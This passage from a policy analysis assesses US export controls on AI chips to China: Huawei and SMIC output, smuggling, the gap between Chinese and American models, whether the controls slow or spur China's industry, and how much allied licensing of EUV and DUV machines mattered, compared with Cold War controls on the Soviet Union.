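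Huawei and SMIC do not publish how many AI chips they make. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year, though he had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Huawei's leading AI chip was then about four-fifths as fast as Nvidia's H100, so 200,000 would equal about 160,000 H100s. Output has probably grown since. Huawei also got some of its supply from outside China. TSMC may have manufactured millions of controlled chips for it despite the restrictions, according to Galeev and Sastry.

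China's total computing power includes these chips as well as Nvidia chips, some bought legally and others obtained by getting around the controls. The December 2026 estimate by Nanos and colleagues implies that China has around a million restricted Nvidia chips, five times Kessler's maximum estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. If both figures are roughly right, Chinese labs still depend heavily on foreign chips.

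The gap in AI models is much smaller. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first released a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. In late 2026 the best openly available Chinese models are still some months behind the leading American ones. China can be five years behind in chipmaking and only months behind in AI because its labs train on foreign chips and learn quickly from published research. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence that Chinese factories can make chips to replace Nvidia's.

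The controls have done less to keep chips from China's weapons laboratories, which need only small numbers of them. The Wall Street Journal found that the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons had obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips, some of which anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site.

### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

Controls raised costs and caused delays within a year. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which covers events up to late 2023, reports that SMIC expected a new plant to start mass production up to six months late because it could not get key equipment. It also reports that the memory chipmaker YMTC was laying off a tenth of its staff and that some Chinese shops charged three times the normal price for a restricted Nvidia graphics card.

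Scarcity can also make a task more expensive. An expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 of Nvidia's H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. The H800 had the same peak speed, but Nvidia had slowed its connections to other chips to satisfy the American rules. Better software can make up some of the difference, as DeepSeek showed when it trained on H800s.

Those who think the controls help China's industry point to this kind of improvisation. They also argue that Chinese suppliers gained customers who, without the controls, would have bought better foreign products. Huawei is building a research centre with 30,000 employees to develop chipmaking equipment, and has hired former ASML employees. But China set up its main state fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls. It would have spent heavily on the industry anyway, so the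 controls can explain only some of the growth since 2022.

Controls could also slow China at first and speed it up later. In an invented example, China would have 100 units of computing power without controls, growing by 50 percent a year. With controls, it starts at 40 units, but its own industry expands faster, so the total grows by 80 percent a year. After two years China has 130 units instead of 225, but it draws level after about five years and then moves ahead. A judgement made after two or three years could therefore be wrong about the long run.

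The following observations would help to separate the two cases.

| What to watch | If controls mainly slow China | If they mainly speed up its industry |
|---|---|---|
| What Chinese labs choose when they can legally buy Nvidia's H200 | They buy it in large numbers | They prefer Chinese chips, without orders from Beijing |
| Price of smuggled chips | Stays far above the normal price | Falls because Chinese chips are good enough |
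| Share of SMIC's advanced chips that work | Stays well below TSMC's | Approaches TSMC's |
| Chinese progress on tools that foreigners still sell freely | As fast as on restricted tools | Slower than on restricted tools |

The last comparison is the most useful, because Chinese firms might have improved without any controls. If they advance just as quickly where they can still buy foreign tools, the controls are probably not the reason for their progress. The price of smuggled chips is harder to interpret, since it would also fall if smugglers brought in more of them. Orders for the H200 under the looser licensing policy of January 2026 could soon provide some evidence.

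### How much credit do the allies deserve?

The CIA (1981) expected broad and lasting Western limits on nonstrategic trade to make Soviet economic problems appreciably worse, but thought American limits alone would have little effect. It thought even the broad limits would probably not make Moscow cut its military programmes. The history of individual products mostly supports the CIA's view of the economic effects.

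| Product | Who controlled it | What the target got |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, 1980s | The United States and Japan, the only makers | The CIA expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American one |
| Silicon for chips | No export controls before 1980, then restricted | Hundreds of tons legally, then more through smugglers |
| Gas-pipeline equipment, 1982 | The United States alone | European firms delivered |
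| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | The Netherlands, home of the only maker, before any delivery to China | No machines from ASML |
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography | The United States first, the Netherlands 329 days later | Many machines |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because supercomputers and EUV machines would be difficult to smuggle under any rules, while silicon is easy to move and kept flowing despite restrictions. The Soviet Union also had trouble building its own supercomputers, which cannot be attributed to an embargo.

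EUV and DUV machines make a better comparison, because ASML makes both and sells them to the same kind of customer. China got no EUV machines, but it had been buying DUV machines for years, including a last rush before the Dutch rules, and SMIC used them to make its 7 nm chips. The timing of the controls therefore mattered, although some of the DUV machines were in China before anyone proposed restricting them.

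The United States had no EUV exports of its own to block, so keeping the machines out of China depended on Dutch licensing, however hard Washington pressed. The allies deserve less credit for limiting China's supply of AI chips, since Washington could stop Nvidia's direct sales without them. But partner countries can affect how many chips reach China through resellers, and the estimate of a million restricted chips suggests that they have so far stopped too few.
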